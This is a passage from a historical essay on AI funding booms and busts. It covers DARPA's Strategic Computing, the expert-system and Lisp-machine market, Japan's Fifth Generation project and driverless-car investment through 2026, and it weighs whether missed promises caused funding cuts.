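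It is harder to say whether Japanese AI research as a whole shrank. Private companies had their own interest in AI, independent of ICOT. In 1986 ICOT and JIPDEC opened a centre to spread AI techniques because many firms were trying out expert systems but lacked established methods for developing them. Feigenbaum, who co-wrote a survey of the finished project, *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993), also chaired an American panel on expert systems in Japan. According to the Stanford University News Service, he told a scientific meeting in February 1994 that there seemed to be few barriers to the technology there: "Companies just do it without endless analysis and discussion." Feigenbaum had promoted expert systems for years, so his impression needs support from sales or staff figures. Haigh warns that the sharp fall in English-language discussion of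 AI may not reflect what happened outside the United States and Britain, and notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

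## Strategic Computing and the expert-system industry, 1983–1993

While Japan was starting its Fifth Generation project, two AI booms began in the United States. DARPA launched Strategic Computing, on which it spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, more than its computing office had spent in its first two decades. Meanwhile, private companies began buying expert systems and the special computers that ran them. Both booms faded around the end of the 1980s. They had different funders, who stopped paying for different reasons, though histories usually treat the two declines as one AI winter.

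### What DARPA promised Congress

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had the idea for the programme. He wanted to improve chips, computers and AI software together and see what uses emerged, because he thought nobody could schedule discoveries. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, was sure that Congress would not pay for that. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes how Cooper got his way. In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had a newly hired computer scientist, Lynn Conway, rewrite the plan with much more emphasis on military uses. Cooper also wanted dates, so Kahn collected forecasts from specialists around the country for schedules running from 1984 to 1993, though only on condition that the document named no author.

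The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes three military applications as central to the pitch to Congress.

| Application | Promise | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous land vehicle (Army) | Drive 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back | Reached 20 km/h in November 1987; cancelled in April 1988 |
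| Pilot's Associate (Air Force) | Take spoken orders and help with flying, tactics and planning; by 1993, expert systems would run five times faster than real time | Ran at a sixth of real time in a 1988 simulation; not in operational use by the end of the 1990s |
| Battle management (Navy) | Assess both sides' forces, simulate options, write operational plans and explain them | Gave the Navy two useful expert systems |

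Roland and Shiman sum up the programme's ambition as a machine that would "see, hear, speak, and think like a human". Its checkable targets were much narrower, such as a speed, a vocabulary size or a number of rules, which made failure easier to see. The narrow targets fit Muehlhauser's finding that the promises of the early 1980s were mostly about useful, limited systems.

Congress clearly relied on the plan, so this promise is better documented than most earlier ones. President Reagan signed the funding into law on 8 December 1983, six weeks after DARPA finished the document. A senior congressional staff member had urged Cooper to spend much more than the $50 million he was requesting for the first year. The promised machines were only part of the plan's appeal. Cooper later admitted that he had used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress, although he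 had visited Japan and thought its researchers were far behind.

In December 1984 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, endorsed the plan's applications, but two members of its panel dissented. One of them, Frederick Brooks, had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers. He thought DARPA was favouring "the glamorous and speculative" over what it could actually do.

### A vehicle that kept passing its tests

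DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta in August 1984 to build the land vehicle, for $10.6 million over three and a half years. Clinton Kelly, who ran the project at DARPA, had asked computer-vision researchers what milestones would be reasonable. He thought the ones they suggested were too cautious and raised them by about 20 per cent. The researchers objected, and they and Kelly agreed on a compromise that still seemed too hard to the researchers, although Kelly thought it was too easy.

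| Demonstration | Requirement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 1985 | 1 km of fairly straight paved road, steering by vision at least 75% of the time | 1,016 m in under 18 minutes (about 3.5 km/h), 870 m of it by vision |
| November 1985 | 10 km/h on a straight road and 3 km/h round a sharp bend, then turn and drive back | Passed, with some erratic driving |
| November 1987 | Top speed of 20 km/h, average of 10 km/h | Top speed of 20 km/h, average of 14 km/h; steered round plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 km/h |

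In the summer of 1987 the vehicle also drove across open country, choosing its own route around gullies and bushes. According to Roland and Shiman, no autonomous vehicle had done this before. It still fell far short of the 1983 promise, since even its top speed that November was only a third of the cross-country speed DARPA had told Congress to expect.

The public tests also distorted the research. DARPA had used the machines to win support for the programme and could not wait for better computers and software before starting on them, so Martin had to build with what it could buy. Its engineers spent months preparing for each demonstration. Shadows and sunlight easily caused errors in the vision software, and different kinds of road needed different programs. One contractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the company couldn't test it in a car park. University researchers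 had expected to try their own ideas on the vehicle but could rarely get time on it. Carnegie Mellon built a cheaper test van, Navlab, instead.

On 6 November 1987, the day after the last demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited the test site near Denver. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin's work but called the project "too much demo-driven". On the panel's advice, DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle only as a test bed for researchers. Few of them wanted it, and running it would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year. DARPA cancelled it in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency. The Army, the intended customer, had no requirement for a robot vehicle, and one officer complained that this one was huge, slow and painted white.

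A missed target is a poor explanation for this decision, because the vehicle had just beaten its target for average speed and the programme still had more than five years to run. The recorded criticism was that the demonstrations were driving the research, though DARPA may have decided that the vehicle would never reach 60 km/h. By 1992 DARPA was already funding autonomous ground vehicles again, this time with the Army's backing.

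### Two projects with willing customers

The Navy helped develop its battle management system and tested it at Pacific Fleet headquarters in Hawaii. By 1987 one expert system, which tracked the readiness of ships, did in 90 minutes work that had taken the staff 15 hours. But it was only one of five planned for the headquarters, and work on three of the others did not start until 1988.

The Pilot's Associate also had customers in Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft, which each agreed to pay half their development costs in the hope of an advantage in the competition to build the next fighter. In a March 1988 simulation, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve, planned a new mission and advised the pilot on evasive action. The Good Science Project reports that it needed 180 minutes of computing for 30 minutes of flight. It had to become 30 times faster to meet the 1993 goal, but the team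 was counting on much faster computers and nobody considered the project late.

The project changed course after this success. Roland and Shiman say that DARPA ordered the Air Force to stop experimenting and produce something that would work in an existing aircraft, partly because a presidential commission wanted the agency to deliver more finished products. The Good Science Project instead says that the Air Force, pleased with the results, chose to make the change. Lockheed's team switched to a more conservative design and gave its final demonstration in June 1992. Officially it was an "unqualified success", but Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist on the project, considered it a failure.

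### Who cut the AI money

Strategic Computing never received as much as DARPA had planned. Roland and Shiman give these figures, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Planned | Received | Main reason for the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | 95 | 68 | DARPA moved some chip research to the missile-defence programme |
| 1986 | 150 | 116 | General cuts to military research and the federal deficit |
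| 1987 | 150 | 102 | DARPA's directors preferred other projects, such as armour and a spaceplane |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 | The programme's best year, but still below plan |
| 1990 | 150 | Under 100 | High-performance computing became a separate programme |

The cuts of 1986 came mainly from the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of December 1985, not from AI's promises. The act required automatic savings across the federal budget, and because President Reagan exempted missile defence and military personnel, the rest of the Pentagon had to absorb more. Within Strategic Computing, hardware lost the most money. Spending on new computer designs for 1986 fell from nearly $40 million to under $25 million, while AI spending fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million and then rose to $22.9 million in 1987.

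The serious cut to AI came after Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987. The office's spending on AI and robotics, including work outside Strategic Computing, fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Strategic Computing had its best-funded year in 1988, so general budget cuts probably explain little of the drop.

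Schwartz thought AI was possible in principle, but he also thought that computers were too slow and that existing methods would not work on larger problems. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon, which no number of rowers could achieve. He argued that a sponsor with limited money should act like a surfer and wait for a good wave. He thought the wave in the late 1980s was parallel computing, which he had researched himself.

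When Schwartz visited Carnegie Mellon, the researchers showed him three years of measured progress in speech, language and autonomous driving. They recalled him replying that he saw no improvement and no new ideas. He nevertheless increased funding for speech and Navlab. Craig Fields, a senior DARPA official, supported Schwartz's cuts and pressed for further ones, and AI managers at the agency had to explain quickly what their field had achieved.

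Schwartz cut AI funding and gave the field's lack of progress as his reason. This is stronger evidence that missed promises led to cuts than anything known about ARPA's cuts in the 1970s. But Schwartz was judging the field's methods, and he had been sceptical before he arrived. He had also never relied on the promises of 1983, which he thought DARPA had sold to Congress in a panic over Japan. He might well have made the same cuts if DARPA had promised nothing.

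Congress had relied on those promises, but there is little sign that it punished DARPA for breaking them. Its members increasingly wanted to see products, and DARPA responded by saying less about the programme. It published no annual report on the programme after 1988, and Fields did not mention it by name in his budget testimony in March 1990. In 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, noticed that DARPA had changed the programme's aims, but Congress did not ask for an explanation.

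Exaggerated promises had also brought in much of the money that AI later lost. Before Strategic Computing, the computing office spent about $14 million a year on AI, and the new programme raised this to $44 million. In 1989, AI and robotics together still received about twice the original sum, before adjusting for inflation. One of DARPA's AI managers then persuaded Fields to restore much of the money for basic AI research in the 1991 budget. It is hard to call this a funding collapse, although some researchers did lose their grants.

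### What expert systems saved and what they cost

Sellers of expert systems promised companies a commercial return. Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM that companies were attracted by the prospect of replacing scarce, expensive specialists with a set of rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the rules that had led to it and asked the specialist for a correction. Edward Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a highly skilled professional. Start-ups multiplied, and one founder remembered about one new company a week.

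The best advertisement for expert systems was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers could order DEC's VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and XCON worked out which parts each order needed and how they fitted together. Its first version used 480 rules. XCON cut delivery times by months, and DEC said that XCON and a related program saved the company more than $40 million a year.

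By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. It could probably afford them. If each cost $150,000 a year (a guess, on the high side for the time), the total was under $9 million, far less than the claimed savings. At the same cost per person, a company that saved a tenth as much would have lost money if it needed more than 26 staff. Few companies had DEC's volume of complicated orders, and the shortage of AI specialists pushed up wages. Writing the rules also took a lot of labor. According to Roland and Shiman, the 475 rules in MYCIN, a medical system from the 1970s, took 20 person-years to produce.

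Haigh blames these costs for the collapse of the market. Companies had bought software to reduce their dependence on experts, then found that they had to hire new experts to maintain it. In a sense this was a broken promise, but about cost rather than capability. XCON did the job DEC wanted, but another buyer could have lost money on a program that worked just as well.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as disputed ideas, became impressive prototypes in universities and industry, and reached the market through start-ups. One of the database start-ups was Oracle, now among the world's most successful companies. Evidently, a technology could survive early doubts if customers could use the product without a team of specialists.

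DARPA tried to make expert systems cheaper to build by paying two California start-ups, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to develop general tools that a customer could load with knowledge about any subject. IntelliCorp's first contract, in 1984, was worth almost $1.3 million. Neither company managed to combine all the features DARPA wanted in one general system, and both eventually went back to their earlier specialities.

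### The Lisp-machine makers in 1987

Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary computers. Two companies that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Symbolics and Lisp Machine Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp. In 1987 Lisp Machine Inc. went bankrupt and Symbolics was losing money.

Cheaper computers are a good alternative explanation for the collapse of the Lisp machine market, which people often call the first sign of the AI winter. By 1987 general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems ran Lisp well enough for many buyers, cost much less and could also do other work. Specialised machines in Japan had the same problem.

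Customers who were disappointed with AI would have stopped buying AI software for any computer, while those who had found a cheaper machine would have kept the software and changed the hardware. DARPA, a large buyer, did the latter. It gave its researchers Lisp machines early in the programme, then moved to general workstations while its AI budget was still growing. Haigh also finds that the phrase "expert system" was most common in books in the late 1980s and that its use fell sharply only in the 1990s. Books lag behind events by a year or two, so 1987 sales figures for expert-system software would be better evidence. On the available evidence, the price of the hardware looks like the main cause.

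### McDermott's forecast, item by item

The 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence felt like a trade show. Drew McDermott of Yale University opened a panel there by describing a "deep unease" that excessive hopes would end in disaster. He then sketched a worst case for the next five years, which some people were already calling the "AI Winter", though he considered it unlikely. Haigh quotes his remarks in Communications of the ACM.

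| McDermott's worst case | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles "fail to roll" | Half right: the vehicle rolled and passed its tests, but DARPA cancelled it and later gave up on machine intelligence as the programme's goal |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government leaves computing at once | Wrong about the government, which saw the project through and funded a successor |
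| Every start-up fails | Exaggerated: the industry shrank badly, but some companies survived in small niches |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other large companies lose interest | Partly right: most companies could not sustain the expense, but DEC still had its 59 maintainers in 1989 |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Wrong: DARPA cut AI by about a third and increased its spending on speech |
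| Researchers rename their projects | Right: much work continued under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition" |

McDermott was right that the mood would turn and that researchers would drop the name "AI". Mentions of AI in books kept falling until 2010, when they were less than a third as common as at their peak. He was much less accurate about money, so Haigh gives him too much credit in writing that his predictions were coming true "just as described" by the end of the decade.

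The order of events also differed from McDermott's scenario, in which famous government projects fail first and everyone else then gets scared. The Lisp-machine makers were already in trouble before DARPA gave up on the vehicle, and Japan's project still had years to run.

### Speech and DART

Strategic Computing met some of its goals. In 1987 a speech system at Carnegie Mellon recognised a 1,000-word vocabulary with 95 per cent accuracy. Roland and Shiman judge that the programme's work on speech and on understanding written language met or exceeded its 1983 goals. Speech projects had numerical tests that showed steady progress, which may be why Schwartz spared them.

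The most celebrated success was DART, a tool for planning military transport that DARPA added after the programme had begun. The US military used it in the Gulf War of 1991, about two years after Schwartz had cut the AI budget. Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART was useful enough to justify everything DARPA had spent on AI under Strategic Computing. The claim is more modest than it sounds, because the programme's AI research cost only about $20 million a year in 1986 and 1987.

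## Driverless cars since 2015

A single government sponsor paid for the military robot vehicle of the 1980s. After 2015, carmakers, technology companies and private investors spent far more on driverless cars. In October 2022 Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, repeated an estimate that the total had passed $100 billion. Several companies had publicly promised driverless cars by a stated year and missed the date. Investment in driverless start-ups then fell by more than half, but by 2026 investors were putting in large sums again.

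Engineers grade automated driving by levels. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes while a person watches the road. At Level 3 the person can look away but has to take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver as long as it stays within set limits, such as one city in good weather. A robotaxi is a Level 4 car that carries paying passengers.

### The promises and their deadlines

In an August 2016 press release reproduced by Electrek (2016), Ford said it intended to have a high-volume Level 4 vehicle for ride sharing in 2021. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*, BMW and Volvo had also chosen 2021, and nearly three dozen companies were working on the technology.

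| Speaker and date | Promise | What existed at the deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ford, August 2016 | High-volume Level 4 vehicle for ride sharing in 2021 | A small service in Miami with safety drivers |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars provide most Lyft rides within five years | Small trials; Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive |
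| General Motors (GM), November 2017 | Large-scale robotaxi service in dense cities in 2019 | None; its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars in two years of production, enough for about a million trips a day | By 2022, a fleet in the hundreds |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None |
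| Musk, July 2025 | Robotaxis available to half the US population by the end of 2025 | A small pilot in Austin with safety monitors in the cars |

It is debatable whether Waymo promised the million trips, since it was describing what its fleet could do, but Ford and Musk made much clearer promises.

### Why the last part took so long

By the mid-2010s test cars could already handle ordinary traffic, but rare events were much harder. If a car's software failed to handle a situation once every 10,000 miles, a private owner would see this about once a year and might think the car nearly perfect. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At the same rate, they would fail more than 3,000 times in those three months with nobody at the wheel.

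Waymo has staff help its cars remotely in some of these cases. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that they did so 161,824 times that quarter, or about once every 200 miles. Bar-Hillel had recommended a similar compromise for machine translation, with a person handling what the machine could not.

Proving that a car is safe takes even more driving. American traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet were exactly that dangerous, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be:

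e^(−1.2 × n ÷ 100,000,000)

If driverless cars were as deadly as human drivers, their chance of having no fatal crashes would fall to 5 per cent at about 250 million miles. A company would therefore need roughly that many miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that its cars had a lower death rate than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would take 50 years. Waymo had driven just over 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March 2026. Injuries and minor collisions are more common, so they give useful evidence much sooner, but a car that rarely has minor collisions could still cause a fatal one. Each large change to the software also makes the older miles less informative.

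Even a car that drives safely in one district is far from being able to drive everywhere. In Ford's *F Q3 2022 Earnings Call* (2022), Farley listed what a robotaxi business needed besides the technology: depots, detailed maps of every service area, an enormous fleet, and extra cars with human drivers for bad weather. A company has to pay for much of this again in each new city.

Musk hoped to avoid the problem with what he called "a general solution that works anywhere". But according to Reuters' *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026), Tesla's executives explained to analysts in July 2026 how regulation differed from city to city.

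### Uber, Ford and General Motors stop paying

Uber left first, selling its self-driving unit to a start-up called Aurora in December 2020 for shares, in a deal that valued the unit at $4 billion. Investors had valued it at $7.25 billion a year earlier (Hu, Bellon and Lee, 2020). Uber also had to invest $400 million in Aurora, and it ended up with about 26 per cent of the company (Smart Cities Dive, 2020). Uber wanted to make a profit in 2021, and The Irish Times' *Uber sells self-driving car division to Aurora Innovation* reports that SoftBank, Benchmark and other investors had privately complained for months about the project's cost and long time frame.

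In October 2022 Ford decided to close Argo AI, the company it had backed since 2017 with a $1 billion commitment, and wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford moved its spending to Level 2 and Level 3 systems, which it could sell in its own cars much sooner, and hired several hundred of Argo's staff to work on them. People familiar with the matter told Fortune (2022) that Volkswagen, the other main owner, withdrew because Ford had.

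GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* puts Cruise's operating losses since 2016 at more than $10 billion, on revenue of less than $500 million. GM expected ending the funding to save over $1 billion a year.

Shareholders in the listed companies also lost heavily. Aurora's shares began trading in November 2021 at about $10 and ended 2022 at little more than $1. Embark, which developed driverless trucks, listed the same month at a value of around $5 billion and agreed in 2023 to sell itself for $71 million. A company keeps the money it has already raised when its share price falls, but raising more becomes very difficult.

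Earlier figures from Crunchbase, a company that tracks start-ups, and later ones from S&P Global show the wider fall and recovery. CryptoRank republished the Crunchbase figures, and Vidal and Gupta (2026) report those from S&P Global.

| Period | Investment, billion dollars | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 12.7 | Venture funding of driverless start-ups |
| 2022 | 5.9 | Same |
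| 2023 | 5.7 | Same |
| 2024, to mid-June | 3.5 | Same |
| 2025 | 10.2 | Private equity in autonomous vehicles and their suppliers |
| 2026, to 28 April | 23.3 | Same |

The two series measure different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But in S&P's series, the figure for the first four months of 2026 was higher than the figure for any full year since at least 2017.

### Missed deadlines, interest rates and an accident

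Investment in driverless cars reached $12.7 billion in 2021, after Musk had missed his deadlines of 2017 and 2020 and GM had missed its deadline of 2019. The missed deadlines therefore didn't drive investors away at the time. Similarly, Georgetown's sponsor had increased its support after the missed translation deadline of 1959.

The effect of the 2021 deadlines on funding is harder to judge because interest rates began to rise a few months later. The US central bank raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5 per cent by mid-2023, and investors put less money into many young companies. In November 2023, PitchBook expected that year's venture investment in all transport technology, including electric vehicles, to be 70 per cent below its 2021 level. Crunchbase's figures show that investment in driverless start-ups fell by 55 per cent from 2021 to 2023. If missed promises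 had caused most of the decline, funding for driverless companies should have fallen more sharply than funding for transport technology as a whole.

The comparison is rough because the wider group includes the driverless companies and because electric-car makers had their own troubles. The recovery also extended beyond driverless cars. Oliver Wyman's *2025’s Mobility Investment Radar Shows Surge In Funding* reports that transport companies of all kinds in the Americas raised $30.1 billion in 2024, almost 54 per cent more than in 2023.

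Delay and higher interest rates also worsen each other's effects. Suppose an investor expects a driverless-car company to pay out $10 billion in five years and discounts future money at 2 per cent a year. The payment is worth $9.1 billion today. It is worth $8.2 billion if it slips to ten years, $7.1 billion if the discount rate rises to 7 per cent, and $5.1 billion if both happen. The delay reduces the value by 9 per cent at the low rate but by 29 per cent at the high one, so neither delay nor higher rates alone can account for the whole loss.

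The causes are clearer for individual companies. Uber sold its self-driving unit when interest rates were close to zero, so high rates can't explain the sale, but the pandemic may have contributed because it had badly hurt Uber's main business.

Argo is the best example so far in this history of a missed capability promise leading to a funding cut. Ford later said, according to Just Auto, that when it invested in Argo in 2017 it had expected to bring Level 4 driving broadly to market by 2021. Ford had set that date itself, and missed it. Its finance chief, John Lawler, told investors that profitable Level 4 driving at scale would "take much longer than we previously expected" and that a meaningful business was at least five years away.

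Lawler's explanation deserves more weight than most public statements by sponsors, because it admitted a mistake and because executives who mislead investors on such a call risk a lawsuit. Ford also gave other reasons. It had planned for Argo to raise money on the stock market, which had become "a lot more challenged", but Farley called this one of perhaps ten factors. He said the biggest was growing confidence in Ford's own staff, which is also the reason most flattering to Ford. With $32 billion in cash, Ford could have kept funding Argo. If Argo had been running a large driverless service in 2021, Ford would probably have kept it, or at least found a buyer.

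GM kept funding Cruise for five years after the missed 2019 deadline. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and dragged her about six metres while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company stopped its driverless service nationwide. It later agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the accident (AP, *GM to retreat from robotaxis*, 2024).

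The accident didn't end the funding directly either. GM put another $850 million into Cruise in June 2024 and stopped funding its robotaxi work only that December. GM (2024) blamed the time and money needed to expand and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market". The accident probably contributed by setting Cruise back a year while Waymo kept growing. GM left a market in which a rival was succeeding, which is almost the opposite of an AI winter, when sponsors stop believing that the technology works.

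### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo's public service reached 14 cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Bloomberg's fleet estimates, cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), range from more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco to a few dozen in the newest cities. They total slightly over 3,600, still far short of the 20,000 Jaguars announced in 2018. In October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could now hail a car.

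Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California that September, 50 per cent more than a year before. Its total for the quarter was 3 per cent lower than the previous quarter's, probably because Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. The cars were also empty for 48 per cent of their miles, up from 41 per cent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may be growing faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing new areas. A record number of rides doesn't prove that the business is profitable, which Ford had doubted.

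Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the state regulator has published data in this form. The regulator counts any contact, however slight, and people seldom report light scrapes, so the rate alone can't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

Tesla is much further behind. By July 2026 its paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles, only 380,000 of them without a safety monitor in the car. Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) described poor service that June. In August the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervisors, according to Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026).

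Waymo, the sector's leader, raised $16 billion in a single round, more than two-thirds of the investment S&P counted in early 2026. S&P's total also includes $1.75 billion for Saronic, which makes unmanned boats. Without those two deals, investors still put in about $5.5 billion in four months, over half of what the whole sector received in 2025.

### Why Alphabet and Tesla's shareholders waited

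Alphabet made a profit of about $60 billion in 2022, mostly from advertising, and could easily pay for Waymo. Ford also had plenty of cash, so wealth alone doesn't explain why Alphabet kept funding the project. But Ford could use its engineers to improve cars it was already selling, while Alphabet had no car business to protect. Alphabet's founders also control most of the votes, so the hedge fund TCI could not force the company to cut Waymo's losses when it urged this in November 2022, a few weeks after Ford gave up on Argo.

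Outside investors are less patient. Elizabeth Todd, a lawyer who advises private equity firms, told Vidal and Gupta that such investors want to see growth and a way to sell their stake within five to ten years. Many resumed investing once Waymo was carrying passengers.

Tesla's shareholders stayed through a decade of missed self-driving dates partly because Musk replaced each missed date with a new one while the software visibly improved, which let investors treat a failure as a delay. Tesla also earned money from selling cars, and from 2016 it charged customers in advance for a self-driving option, so it didn't need a sponsor to renew a grant each year. A shareholder who loses faith in Musk's forecasts can only sell to someone who still believes them. The share price may fall, but Tesla keeps its cash and its engineers.

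Investors were still paying for the promise of driverless cars in July 2026. Tesla was then worth $1.48 trillion, more than 166 times its expected yearly earnings, which implies earnings of about $9 billion. At 25 times earnings, a generous multiple for a carmaker, it would have been worth about $220 billion. Most of the remaining value depended on robotaxis and humanoid robots that Tesla had yet to sell in quantity.

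On 23 July Tesla's shares fell 9.8 per cent, cutting its market value by more than $140 billion, after Musk and his executives spoke more cautiously about the robotaxi rollout. Investors had known since January that Tesla had missed its target for 2025. They seem to have reacted more to Musk's changed forecast than to the missed target, though other news in the results may have contributed. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that shareholders re-elected Musk to the board at the annual meeting on 3 December. He told them that Tesla would sell "a few" of its Cybercabs, two-seat cars without a steering wheel, that month and many more in 2027.

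## What the past cases have in common and where they differ

Ford's closure of Argo is the only case so far in which a funder relied on a dated promise, saw it fail and publicly gave the failure as a reason for stopping. In each of the other nine cases below, at least one of those steps is missing or disputed.

| Case | Did the funder rely on a dated promise? | Did it fail visibly? | Did the funder cite the failure? | Money withdrawn | Other causes |
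| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine translation | Loosely; sponsors relied on a general hope | Yes | No record from the sponsors; their committee cited poor output | Georgetown: $438,000 in 1961, nothing after 1963 | Plenty of cheap human translators |
| ARPA's general AI and robotics | No; the grants had no targets | Simon's chess date, yes | Only by hearsay | No total | Military-use rules, new officials |
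| ARPA's speech programme | Yes, with numbers | Mostly no | No | $3 million a year, not renewed | Tight money, no usable device |
| British AI | None found | Disputed | Its reviewer did | No total | Quarrels, price of a computer |
| Japan's Fifth Generation | Yes | Partly | No | From 7.0 to 3.6 billion yen in the last year | Planned end, new programme |
| Strategic Computing | Yes | Partly | An official cited lack of progress | AI and robotics: $47 million to under $31 million | That official's preference for parallel computing |
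| Expert systems and Lisp machines | Buyers expected savings | For many buyers | Rarely known | No total | Upkeep costs, cheaper workstations |
| Argo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ford closed it | Weak stock market, use for the engineers elsewhere |
| Cruise | Yes | Yes | It cited time, cost and competition | Over $1 billion a year | Waymo's lead, an accident |
| Driverless start-ups together | Often | Yes | Rarely known | $12.7 billion in 2021, $5.7 billion in 2023 | Higher interest rates |

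The gaps in the money column matter most for the first AI winter. The account of that winter depends on machine translation, ARPA's AI work in the 1970s and British AI, and nobody has a before-and-after funding total for any of the three.

Of the missed promises, those of human-level machines explain the funding collapses least. Muehlhauser reports that a search for published forecasts of such machines found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computer power. Simon's twenty-year forecast of 1960 reached its deadline in 1980, just as that decade's boom began. According to a textbook Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

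### What was present when sponsors left

Georgetown depended on one sponsor, and British university researchers largely did too. If each sponsor has a 30 per cent chance of leaving, a project with one sponsor has a 30 per cent chance of losing all its funding, while a project with three equal and independent sponsors has a 2.7 per cent chance (0.3³). The average loss is 30 per cent in both cases, but a total loss is more likely with one sponsor. Real sponsors also copy each other, as Volkswagen did when it followed Ford out of Argo, so having several gives less protection than this calculation suggests. A single determined sponsor can also keep a project going when others would have given up, as Alphabet did with Waymo.

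Official reviews came before some of the funding losses in machine translation and British AI, but a harsh review is better evidence that a sponsor was losing faith than that the review caused the cut. Sponsors often order reviews because they already have doubts. The CIA had stopped paying Georgetown before the ALPAC committee first met, and the head of the British research council was writing about "charlatans" when he invited Lighthill to review AI. A review can still turn scattered doubts into a verdict that everyone has to answer. Other reviews helped the field, as when the Defense Science Board endorsed Strategic Computing in 1984.

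The availability of a cheaper alternative seems to matter more than a missed promise. A sponsor disappointed by a late machine can wait, unless something else will do the job now or make better use of the money. Contract translators, ordinary workstations and Ford's driver-assistance systems were all such alternatives. The workstations ruined the Lisp-machine makers even though no promise had been broken.

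Projects with paying users were more likely to keep their funding. DEC kept its expert systems because they saved it money. The main exception is Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the trade ministry funded to the end although it had almost no outside users.

Several cuts also came after a new official took over. The speech programme lost its planned second phase after Roberts left ARPA, and Schwartz cut AI soon after he arrived. A new official can abandon a predecessor's promise without admitting a mistake. But DARPA's managers change every few years, so many cuts would follow a new arrival by chance.

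### Missed promises without cuts, and cuts without missed promises

People usually compile lists of AI winters by starting with the funding collapses and then looking for the promises that came before them. Sorting cases by both promise and outcome shows a different pattern.

| | Large cut within five years | No large cut within five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promise missed | Georgetown's translation project; Argo | Simon's forecasts for 1967 and 1980; Tesla's first self-driving dates; forecasts of automated driving and diagnosis by 2020 |
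| Promise largely kept | ARPA's speech programme; the Lisp-machine makers | Speech research under Strategic Computing |

Testing whether missed promises lead to funding cuts requires comparing the share of missed promises that were followed by cuts with the share of kept promises that were. Suppose that 80 of 100 research programmes miss their promises and 20 keep them. Sponsors cut 16 of the 80 and 4 of the 20, which is one in five in both groups, so missing a promise makes no difference. A historian who studies only the 20 cuts will still find a missed promise before 16 of them, or 80 per cent, and may conclude that missed promises are dangerous.

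Nobody can calculate those shares for AI yet. The examples in the table are not a random sample, so counting them would not give a reliable estimate, but they show that a missed promise is neither necessary nor sufficient for a cut. Where a case falls in the table also depends on the five-year limit. With a two-year limit, Georgetown would move to the right, because its sponsor gave it more money after the missed date and stopped only later.

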